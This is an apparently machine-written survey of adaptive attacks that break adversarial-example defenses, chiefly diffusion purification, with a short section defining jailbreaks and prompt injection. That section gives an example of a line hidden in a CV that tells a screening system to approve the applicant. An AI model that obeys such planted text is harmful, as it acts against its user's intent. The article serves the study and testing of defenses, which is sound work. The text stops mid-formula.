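# Adaptive-attack breaks of diffusion purification and language-model safeguards since 2020

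## How defenses were tested and broken before 2020

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In a common illustration, also used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), an image classifier labels a picture of a panda correctly but gives a different label to a copy that looks the same to a human. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible change to an image could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. It also reported that images built to fool one network tended to fool others, even ones with a different number of layers or different training data.

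Researchers responded with defenses, and other researchers broke most of them. Carlini (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, put the number of papers proposing defenses at several hundred. Usually, a defense's inventors tested it against known attacks and reported good results, then another team designed an attack for that particular defense and the protection shrank or disappeared. Since 2020 the same thing has happened to diffusion models that clean attacked images and to measures meant to prevent misuse of language models. The vocabulary for describing these later cases and most of the methods for testing them date from before 2020.

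### The attacker's problem

Whether a defense works depends on what the attacker can do, so a test needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve, and what resources the attacker has. A white-box attacker can see the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Tests on images usually cap the change to any pixel value at a number ε. A common choice on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color pictures in ten classes, is 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real attackers poorly, but defend them as useful because a model that fails under so narrow a limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

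Within the limit, the attacker looks for the input on which the classifier does worst. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct label, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

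where the expression between the bars stands for the largest change to any one pixel value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a defense around the same formula. In their version of adversarial training, the developer chooses the network's weights so that even this maximum stays low, and the method became one of the few that later attacks did not defeat.

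Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a network of realistic size, so attackers approximate it. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the original image and computes the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. It then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the limit if the step has gone too far, and repeats:

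$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ projects the result back into the allowed set. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), takes a single step of this kind.

Testers report either robust accuracy, the share of inputs a defended classifier still gets right under attack, or attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or targets on which the attacker reaches the goal. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because the tester counts an image as safe whenever the attack fails, and a better attack might succeed. Random testing does not solve this problem, because it can miss a rare fault that an attacker would search for deliberately. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system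 that fails once in a billion tries, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

The value of a robustness figure depends largely on the attack used to measure it. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks built without regard to the defense being tested. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against that particular defense.

### Ten detectors and nine defenses

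By 2017, attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, and several groups had turned to detecting and rejecting such inputs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers and evaded them all. Two of the methods trained a network to recognize adversarial examples as a separate category. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, both caught about 98% of attacks by someone unaware of the detector. When Carlini and Wagner targeted the classifier and detector together, their attack succeeded every time, with image changes only about 10% larger than on an unprotected network.

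The ten did not all do equally badly. Against tailored attacks five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The most stubborn was dropout randomization, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced the trouble to their own loss function, which gave the optimizer poor guidance, and wrote another. The second attack succeeded 98% of the time. Had they stopped after the first, they would have reported a defense that mostly held. (They still judged this one "not completely broken", since on CIFAR-10 the attack needed changes about five times larger than before, though still invisible ones.)

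A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explained why many defenses had appeared robust. It examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are missing, wrong or noisy, so gradient-based attacks fail even though the model is still vulnerable. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within each defense's original threat model. The other two defenses were forms of adversarial training, and their claims stood.

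Obfuscated gradients come in three kinds, and each needs its own remedy.

*Shattered gradients* arise when a defense contains a step with no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which of a series of thresholds the value exceeds. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient doesn't show an attacker which way to change the pixel. The encoding's inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30% with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defense unchanged in the forward pass but substitutes a similar, smooth function for the problematic step when computing the gradient. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model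 easier to attack.

*Stochastic gradients* come from randomness at test time. One ICLR defense resized and padded every image at random before classifying it, which made the gradient for one random draw a poor guide to the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), a method that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had developed for a different purpose. They wanted objects that fool a classifier from any angle, so they averaged the gradient over many simulated viewpoints, and they 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labeled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Against a randomized defense, the attacker averages over the defense's own random choices $r$ in the same way:

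$$\nabla_x \,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y).$$

In its original evaluation, the resizing defense kept 32.8% accuracy against the strongest attack tried. An attack over a wider range of random choices had been dismissed as "computationally impossible". With EOT, accuracy fell to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten trials.

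*Vanishing or exploding gradients* appear when a defense feeds the output of one network computation into the next many times over. As the gradient passes back through this chain, it can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. PixelDefend is the most important example for later work, and its paper described the method as purifying images. It used a generative model, a network trained on what ordinary images look like, to shift each input toward a more probable image nearby before passing it to the classifier. The paper reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and set aside an attack on the whole chain, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. BPDA made it unnecessary to compute those gradients, and accuracy dropped to 9%. Defense-GAN, which rests on nearly the same idea, was the only one of the seven defenses to be just partially broken, with the attack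 succeeding 45% of the time.

Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of the problem that testers can look for. A one-step attack may beat one with many steps, or an attacker who cannot see the gradients may beat one who can. An attack may fail even with no limit on the changes, or random guessing may find adversarial examples that a gradient-based search misses. The thermometer paper's own results showed one of these symptoms. Adversarial examples made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%.

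### The advice of 2019

With these breaks in hand, Carlini and colleagues, a group of nine that included people who had built defenses as well as people who had broken them, wrote down how a defense ought to be tested. Much of the later story turns on which of these points the testers followed:

- State a threat model, and assume the attacker knows how the defense works. The defender may keep something small secret, such as random numbers drawn fresh for each input, if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract it.
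- Attack the whole defense from end to end, with a loss function that fits it. Existing attacks at their default settings are not enough. Nor is the attack that the developer trained the model against.
- If the defense is random, average over the randomness. First check that the attack works with the random choices held fixed.
- If a step has no usable derivative, put a smooth approximation in its place when computing gradients.
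- Run the attack until it stops improving. Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate.
- Try at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that uses only the final label. If these do better than the gradient-based attack, the gradients are probably hiding something. (Against randomized defenses, though, the gradient-free attacks of the time did badly, so their failure proved little there.)
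- Report results input by input, counting an input as lost if any of the attacks succeeds on it.
- Compare new defenses with old ones at the accuracy the old ones kept under the strongest known attack, and release the code and the trained model.

The group did not intend its checklist as a recipe. They wrote that a worthless defense could satisfy every item, and that some of the strongest known defenses did not satisfy them all. They were firmest about adaptive attacks, and considered tests against an attacker unaware of the defense a bare minimum with no bearing on later attacks. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in their 2017 paper only to show how weak some detectors were. By 2019 they regretted not having made this clear, because they did not want later papers to cite theirs to justify such tests.

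In his talk that August, Carlini warned against testing defenses the way developers normally test models, on data held back from training. He wrote in his slides that a "hold out" set is not an adaptive attack. He also compared the standards of cryptography and machine learning. In his rough figures, a cipher should give an attacker a success rate of 2⁻¹²⁸, and cryptographers call it broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. In machine learning, a defense was considered good if half of all attacks succeeded and broken if all of them did.

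### Thirteen defenses that had faced adaptive attacks

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of defenses whose developers had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences, almost all with an adaptive test in the original paper, and circumvented every one without new techniques. The original testers had often reused an adaptive attack that had worked on an earlier defense, without asking what the new defense changed.

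A small flaw in the original test of ME-Net made the defense look stronger than it was. ME-Net deletes random pixels, reconstructs the image from the rest and classifies the reconstruction. The original test drew on earlier work and used BPDA to get past the reconstruction step. It restarted the attack several times to handle the randomness, but each step still relied on the gradient from a single random draw. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced this attack, which left 35% robust accuracy on the standard model and 50% on a version with adversarial training. When they added EOT, which averages gradients over many random draws, the figures fell to 15% and 32%. The second figure was lower than adversarial training achieved without ME-Net.

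EOT alone was not always enough to break a defense either. One detector added noise to each image and rejected those whose class scores shifted too much. Its original evaluation used EOT and still found few successful attacks. This was because the attack, like ordinary ones, pushed the classifier to be extremely confident in the wrong answer, and the detector partly picked up on that unusual confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for images whose scores resembled those of an ordinary picture from another class, which reduced the detection rate from the published 71.4% to zero.

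A circumvented defense could still retain some robustness. The team at first expected a defense based on adversarially trained detectors to resist their attacks. They reduced its robustness from 55% to 37% in one version and from 30% to 11% in another, and doubted that anyone could push it much lower. They chose each paper because it illustrated a distinct idea, not at random, so their success against all thirteen defenses does not estimate the failure rate for the whole field. But they chose the papers before knowing the results and reported every case, and researchers behind twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed the findings.

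A good adaptive attack takes so much judgment that an automatic test looks attractive. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that a tester can run without tuning. Two are improved forms of PGD, and one is black-box. On more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack almost always gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 of them the drop was more than 10%. Some of those papers had tried to follow the 2019 advice. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, which seems right, since a fixed set of attacks cannot be designed around a defense nobody has invented yet. Tramèr and colleagues attacked four of the same defenses with hand-designed attacks, and on two of these AutoAttack succeeded only partly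 while their attacks succeeded completely. Testers also could not apply AutoAttack directly to defenses that detect and reject inputs. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust.

### From images to language models

Language models raise the same difficulty in two forms, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in data a model reads, that makes it act against its user's intent. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. The system may obey the line instead of only reading it as part of the document. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's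 National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this is hard to prevent because language models do not inherently distinguish between data and instructions, and the available countermeasures try to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it.

Both are worst-case problems in the sense of the formula above, because the attacker chooses the input, can try many, and needs only one that works. A model's refusal rate on a fixed list of harmful requests therefore has the same weakness as robust accuracy under a static test. The rate measures only how the model responds to the requests on the list, and an attacker can write others.

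Language-model safeguards lack much of what made the image problem manageable, however. For images, the threat model can be stated in one line, and the classifier's label is either right or wrong. A chatbot user can send any text, with no ε as a limit, and whether the reply is harmful is often a matter of judgment. *Position* (2025) describes progress as slow even on small changes to images, which it calls a "toy" problem. It describes the language-model versions as less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder still to evaluate.

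## How diffusion purification works and why it looked robust

Researchers remained interested in cleaning images with generative models after the 2018 attacks on PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. A purifier doesn't change the classifier, so a developer can put one in front of a model already in use. It is also trained only on ordinary images, whereas adversarial training prepares a network mainly for the kind of attack used in training. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) blamed the poor performance of earlier purifiers on their generative models, which produced poor images, missed part of the variety in the data or used too little randomness. Diffusion models had recently surpassed older generators in image quality and looked like a remedy.

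The team's defense, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before classification, a procedure known as diffusion purification. *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) described a similar earlier defense, which added random noise to attacked images before cleaning them with a related kind of model. Its cleaning stage, however, did not retrace the noising stage step by step, as a diffusion model does.

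### From noise back to an image

The forward process of a diffusion model gradually adds Gaussian noise to an image until nothing of the image remains. The reverse process gradually removes noise, using a neural network trained on noisy copies of ordinary images. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and runs the whole reverse process. DiffPure starts from an image with only some noise added and runs only the last part of the reverse process.

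Time $t$ goes from 0, the image as it arrived, to 1, pure noise. The defender chooses a stopping time $t^*$ in between. Many small doses of Gaussian noise add up to one large dose, so DiffPure can noise the attacked image $x_a$ in a single calculation:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,z, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}.$$

Here $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\beta$ is the rate at which noise enters. As $t^*$ grows, $\alpha$ falls from 1 toward 0, so the image fades while the noise gets stronger.

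DiffPure then runs the reverse process from $t^*$ back to 0. In continuous time this is a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes motion with a random push at every instant:

$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[x + 2\,s_\theta(x,t)\big]\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}.$$

The trained network outputs $s_\theta$, which points toward images that are more probable at that noise level. The last term adds random noise. Time runs backward, so $dt$ is negative. Nie and colleagues solved the equation numerically in steps of 0.001, or 100 steps for $t^* = 0.1$. An ordinary classifier then labels the purified image.

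The choice of $t^*$ is a compromise, because too little noise leaves the attacker's changes in place, while too much also removes the content of the picture, which the model may then replace with something from another class. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, Nie and colleagues mostly used $t^* = 0.1$. Under the usual noise schedule, this keeps about 95% of each pixel's value and adds noise with a standard deviation about five times the largest change the attacker may make. Against one of their attacks, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 increased robust accuracy from 77.43% to 81.40% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.03% to 89.02%. Beyond some point, more noise lowered both accuracies. The best setting also depended on the data, and for portraits from CelebA-HQ the team used 0.4 and 0.5.

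### What the theorem covers

Nie and colleagues backed the method with a theorem about the forward process. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising up to time $t$, and $q_t$ the distribution of attacked images after the same treatment. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they coincide. The theorem states that

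$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) \le 0,$$

with equality only if $p_t = q_t$. Clean and attacked images therefore become statistically more alike as noise goes in, which Nie and colleagues took to mean that the attack is "washed out".

The result is correct but weaker than it sounds. The proof doesn't require the second distribution to consist of attacked images. Photographs of cats and photographs of dogs also grow more alike under noise, which is why a large $t^*$ destroys the label along with the attack. The theorem also shows only that the two distributions get closer, not how close they are at the $t^*$ the defense uses.

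It also compares whole populations of images, while an attacker submits one image of their own choosing. *LoRID* (2024), which proposes a related purifier, proves a similar theorem, notes that it applies "at the distribution level" and analyzes single images separately. The noising formula shows how much this matters. For one image $x$ and its attacked copy $x + \delta$, noising produces two Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and the divergence between them is

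$$\frac{\alpha(t^*)\,\|\delta\|^2}{2\,(1-\alpha(t^*))}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values. If the attacker changes each by the full 8/255, the divergence at $t^* = 0.1$ is still about 50. Two distributions that far apart barely overlap, so an observer who knew both images could almost always tell which one the noise had been added to. The noise hides the change in any single value, but the pattern of changes across all the values remains detectable.

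Whether that remaining pattern does any harm depends on the denoiser and the classifier. An attacker who can see both can search for a change to the input whose remaining pattern leads to the wrong label. The theorem doesn't cover the denoiser or the classifier, so it doesn't limit how successful this search can be.

A second theorem in the paper does concern single images. With high probability, and provided the network's output stays bounded, the purified image $\hat{x}(0)$ satisfies

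$$\|\hat{x}(0) - x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma(t^*)\,C_s,$$

where $\gamma(t^*)$ is half the total noise rate up to $t^*$ and $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ are constants. The first term on the right is the size of the attacker's own change, and the other two grow with $t^*$. The bound is therefore tightest when there is no purification at all. It limits how far purification can carry an image from the original, which is a reason to keep $t^*$ small, but it does not show that purification removes the attack. (Other researchers have since used diffusion denoisers in defenses with certified guarantees for individual inputs.)

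Later measurements also fit poorly with the idea that purification washes out adversarial changes. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that purification moves CIFAR-10 images farther from the clean originals. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond to small changes in an image and finds that they rarely reverse those changes. More often they smooth the changes into a consistent direction, which weakens the attack without restoring the original image.

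### The memory problem and the adjoint method

Because theory had settled so little, the case for DiffPure rested on how well it withstood attacks, and it was hard to attack. A white-box attacker needs a gradient, normally computed by backpropagation, which works backward through every operation using the intermediate results of the forward run. These results fit in memory for an ordinary classifier, but DiffPure runs a large network at every denoising step, so the memory required grows in proportion to the number of steps. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) puts the depth of the whole computation at thousands of layers, enough to cause the same vanishing and exploding gradients that had protected PixelDefend in its original test.

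Most earlier purification papers tested only with black-box attacks or replaced the true gradient with an approximation such as BPDA. This made their results hard to compare with those for adversarially trained networks, which were tested with AutoAttack using exact gradients.

Nie and colleagues set out to compute the full gradient instead. They used the adjoint method, which Li, Wong and colleagues had extended to random processes in *Scalable Gradients for Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) to train models of such processes. The method starts with the classifier's gradient with respect to the purified image. A second differential equation describes how this gradient changes going backward through the purification. The solver follows that equation from the purified image to the noised one, reconstructing each intermediate image along the way instead of storing it. The reconstruction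 must use the same random noise as the original run, and Li and colleagues showed how to regenerate that noise from a single stored seed. Memory use therefore stays constant regardless of the number of steps, although computing time grows slightly faster than the number of steps. The initial noising has a simple formula that is easy to differentiate, so the attacker obtains a gradient for the entire defense.

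The drawback of the adjoint method is numerical error. Li and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the computed gradient approaches the true one as the steps shrink toward zero, but real solvers take finite steps. Nie and colleagues cut the step size to a tenth and found that robust accuracy barely changed. They also found that the error shrank with the step size in a one-dimensional example with a known answer. Neither check compared the adjoint gradient with an exact one on the real defense, which has a trained network and thousands of pixel values.

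In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) questioned DiffPure's evaluation because its method of computing gradients depended on the solver. When they re-tested DiffPure with gradients computed differently, they found much lower robust accuracy. They still credited the DiffPure paper with recognizing that purifiers need adaptive white-box tests. DiffPure's evaluation was unusually thorough compared with earlier work on purification.

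### The original results

Nie and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their classifiers included a vision transformer and two common families of image network, ResNets and WideResNets. They used pretrained diffusion models from earlier projects.

For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Nie and colleagues mainly used Croce and Hein's AutoAttack with adjoint gradients and EOT, using 20 random purifications for each gradient. They ran both the standard version of AutoAttack and the version for randomized defenses, and reported the lower robust accuracy. Purifying and classifying one CIFAR-10 image at $t^* = 0.1$ took 10.56 seconds on a V100 graphics processor, compared with 0.055 seconds for classification alone. An attack repeats the purification many times, so they measured robust accuracy on 512 randomly chosen images per dataset.

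The table compares DiffPure with the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture, among those trained without extra data.

| Dataset and limit | Classifier | Best adversarial training | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 65.24% | 70.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.60% | 71.29% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 37.89% | 40.93% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 39.25% | 44.39% |
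| ImageNet, 4/255 | DeiT-S (transformer) | 35.50% | 43.18% |

The paper reported gains of up to 5.44 points on CIFAR-10 (its own table implies 5.40) and 7.68 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet gain is less certain than it looks, because the paper took the competing method's score from another paper instead of retesting that method on the same 512 images. On CIFAR-10, when the limit on the attack applied to the overall size of the change to the image instead of the largest change to any pixel value, DiffPure led by only 0.26 points on the smaller WideResNet (78.58% against 78.32%) and trailed by 0.26 points on the larger one (80.60% against 80.86%).

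DiffPure's advantage was clearest against attacks that the competing models had not been trained to resist. One such attack slightly distorts the image by moving pixels instead of changing their values. A ResNet-50 trained to resist limited changes to pixel values kept 49.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under that type of attack, but only 4.8% under the distortion attack. With DiffPure, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training kept 70.0% under the first attack and 55.0% under the second.

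The results also passed several of the checks that had exposed earlier defenses. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller WideResNet, robust accuracy was 89.58% against adversarial examples made for the bare classifier, 85.42% against a black-box attack called Square, 81.40% against BPDA with EOT, and 70.64% against AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. Attacks with more information did better, as expected when gradients are useful. Nie and colleagues took the Square result as direct evidence that DiffPure did not depend on hiding its gradients. That conclusion was too strong, given the 2019 warning that gradient-free attacks did badly against randomized defenses. The ranking of the attacks showed that the adjoint gradients helped the attack, but not that they were accurate.

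Nie and colleagues also replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic version that used the same diffusion model. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They suggested that randomness itself protects the classifier. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) give this some support in *Purify++*, where they point out that if both noising and denoising were deterministic, the round trip would return the attacked image. But randomness also makes gradients noisier and an attack less efficient, so the 31-point difference could partly reflect a weaker attack on the random version, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

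### The guided variant

*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) proposed GDMP, a variant that replaces one long purification with several short ones, so that changes that survive one round may disappear in the next. To keep the picture from drifting, GDMP pulls it at each denoising step toward the attacked image, which is still very close to the original. Too strong a pull would bring the attack back, so the pull is strong while noise still hides the attacker's changes and weakens as the noise clears. The paper's headline figures, 90.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.94% on ImageNet, were measured against an attacker who sees the classifier but not the purifier. Against BPDA with EOT, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.57%.

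Even the lower figure came from an attack poorly suited to the defense. GDMP's diffusion model works in discrete steps, and Kang and colleagues explain that the adjoint method does not apply to such models. BPDA avoids this problem by computing gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, this works reasonably well for blurring or JPEG compression, which barely change an image, but badly for diffusion purifiers, which substantially change even clean images.

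## What re-testing diffusion purification found

Between 2023 and 2026, five research groups re-tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 using attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. Its robust accuracy fell from about 71% to between 17% and 47%, according to the groups' headline figures. Better gradients explain much of the drop. The figures differ mostly because the groups handled randomness differently. A purifier may classify the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

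### Gradients from a shorter purification

Lee and Kim kept the attack the same but changed how it computed gradients. Their surrogate process removes the same total amount of noise as DiffPure in far fewer, larger steps, so the whole computation fits in memory and ordinary backpropagation can run through it. The attacker uses the surrogate only to work out how to change the image, and the changed image is still evaluated against the full defense.

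The re-test used PGD with EOT on 512 images. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used surrogate gradients. The robust accuracy of GDMP, the guided variant, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%.

Surrogate gradients are exact only for a slightly different defense, so the comparison shows that the adjoint gradients were worse than a rough approximation, but not how far they were from the true gradients. Lee and Kim tested the adjoint gradients more directly on SODEF, a defense that also relies on a differential equation but is small enough for exact gradients. With adjoint gradients, SODEF's accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.76%, which looked like an improvement on the 53.69% of the same classifier without it. With exact gradients, SODEF's accuracy fell to 49.28%, which showed that it had made the classifier less robust.

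The new gradients also reversed a conclusion about GDMP's guidance, which pulls purification toward the attacked image. Under BPDA, robust accuracy stayed between 74% and 76% with or without guidance. Under surrogate gradients, it was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% when the guidance compared pixel values, and 6.88% when it compared image structure. Guidance gave the attacker a second way to influence the purifier, which BPDA had not taken into account.

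AutoAttack with surrogate gradients left DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy, nearly 17 points more than PGD with EOT did. Lee and Kim recommended PGD with EOT for testing purifiers, with backpropagation through the entire defense where memory allows and through a surrogate process where it does not.

### Recomputing the steps

An attacker can avoid the memory problem without approximating anything. The technique, gradient checkpointing, was already common in training large networks. Suppose each denoising step turns a partly cleaned image $x_k$ and some fresh noise $z_k$ into the next image, $x_{k-1} = D_k(x_k, z_k)$. By the chain rule,

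$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k} = \left(\frac{\partial D_k(x_k, z_k)}{\partial x_k}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{k-1}}.$$

The attacker works backward from the classifier, so the last factor is already known at this step. The other factor depends only on $x_k$ and $z_k$, which are each the size of one image, so the attacker can store them for every step. The network's internal results from each step would fill the memory, so the attacker discards them. During the backward pass, the attacker reruns one step at a time from its stored input, computes the derivative, and discards the internal results again.

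Checkpointing gives an exact gradient because it reruns each step with the same input and noise as the original run, so the derivative is the same. The adjoint method only reconstructs the intermediate images, and if a reconstruction is wrong, it computes the derivative at the wrong image. Checkpointing needs the network memory of one step and takes about twice the computing time.

Kang and colleagues applied this idea to attacks on purifiers in DiffAttack. They also added a second objective, which pushes partly denoised images away from the noised images at the same noise level, so the attacker gets a signal from the middle of the chain as well as the end. They reported 46.88% robust accuracy for DiffPure with the smaller WideResNet, 45.31% with the larger one, and 28.13% with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. But *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) points out that DiffAttack still used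 the adjoint method for DiffPure itself. Exact gradients therefore cannot explain those results.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, did use checkpointing against DiffPure and measured 45.83% robust accuracy. They compared this with the 51.13% that Lee and Kim had measured using surrogate gradients on the larger WideResNet, so exact gradients lowered accuracy by about five more points. Doubling the number of attack steps, or the number of random purifications behind each gradient, changed the result by less than half a point, so the attack had stopped improving, as the 2019 advice requires.

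The same group ran its attack on other purifiers. A DiffPure variant with repeated rounds of noisy refinement kept 43.75%, a guided version 22.07%, and a method that adjusts images to make them more probable under the diffusion model 13.28%. Li and colleagues were also promoting their own defense, ADBM, which retrains the diffusion model on attacked images to turn them back into clean ones. ADBM kept 47.7%, against 42.2% for DiffPure with the same few denoising steps, and results varied by about two points between runs.

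Checkpointing is easy to get wrong. A 2024 re-test by Liu and colleagues used it and still reported 62.11% for DiffPure. When Kassis and colleagues repeated the experiment with corrected code and fewer attack steps, they got 48.05%. They suspect a rounding problem in several earlier attacks. A widely used software library stores time in a different number format from the code that reruns the steps, so their time values diverge and the network receives slightly wrong noise levels. On a test image with DiffPure's 100 steps, the resulting error was as large as the gradient.

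With one purification per image, the corrected gradients did no better than Lee and Kim's surrogate had done on the same classifier. They did better when the label came from a vote over ten purified copies, lowering DiffPure's accuracy to 39.45%, compared with 43.75% for the surrogate gradients.

### A purifier that hid its gradients

MimicDiffusion had reported some of the highest scores of any purifier, including 92.67% on CIFAR-10 with the smaller WideResNet. It generates a new image from pure noise instead of cleaning the attacked one. It uses the attacked image only as guidance, nudging the new image toward it at each step.

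The input can therefore affect the output only through the nudges, each of which is a gradient. To learn how the input affects the label, an attacker has to differentiate those gradients, which standard software doesn't do by default. Kassis and colleagues concluded that the original test had never computed a meaningful gradient. Once they included the missing derivatives, MimicDiffusion's accuracy under attack was 2.73% when an image counted as lost if any purification of it failed, and 25.78% when a vote over 128 purified copies decided the label. The drop from 92.67% to 2.73% therefore reflects both better gradients and stricter scoring. Even under the more lenient vote, MimicDiffusion scored below DiffPure.

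GDMP's earlier tests had the same gap. Kassis and colleagues found that, on one image, leaving out the guidance route produced an error more than 10,000 times the size of the correct gradient.

### One purification or many

Even with exact gradients, evaluators must decide what counts as a successful attack on a randomized defense. DiffPure's inventors and most of those who re-tested it purified each finished adversarial example once and checked the resulting label.

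A purifier's measured robustness depends on whether the attacker or the defender can repeat the purification. Suppose each purification of an attacked image has a 10% chance of ending in the wrong label. A test that purifies each image once will measure about 90% robust accuracy. If the attacker can submit the same image ten times, the probability that all ten labels are right is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. If the defender instead purifies the image ten times and takes the most common label, at least five of the ten labels must be wrong for the vote to fail, which happens less than 0.2% of the time.

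Another purifier might always fail on one image in ten and never on the rest. It would also score 90% on a single try, but neither retries nor voting would change its score. A test that purifies each image only once cannot distinguish the two. Voting can also hurt the defender. If 60% of an image's purifications go wrong, a single try still succeeds 40% of the time, but a vote among many purified copies almost always fails.

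DiffHammer, an attack from 2024, came with a measure for the attacker who retries. Kassis and colleagues define this worst-case robustness as follows. Take $S$ images and purify each one $N$ times, and let $A_i^{(j)}$ be 1 if purification $i$ of image $j$ gets the wrong label and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{worst-case robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\max_{1 \le i \le N} A_i^{(j)}.$$

The defense fails on an image if it fails on any one of the $N$ copies. DiffHammer considers a login system that blocks a user after about ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues add that senders of spam or phishing messages can often retry without limit.

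They propose a majority vote for the defender. With $K$ purified copies $\hat{x}^{(1)}, \dots, \hat{x}^{(K)}$ of an input and a classifier $M$, the defense outputs

$$\mathrm{MV}_K(x) = \mathrm{mode}\{M(\hat{x}^{(1)}), \dots, M(\hat{x}^{(K)})\},$$

and its robustness is the share of attacked images on which this label is correct:

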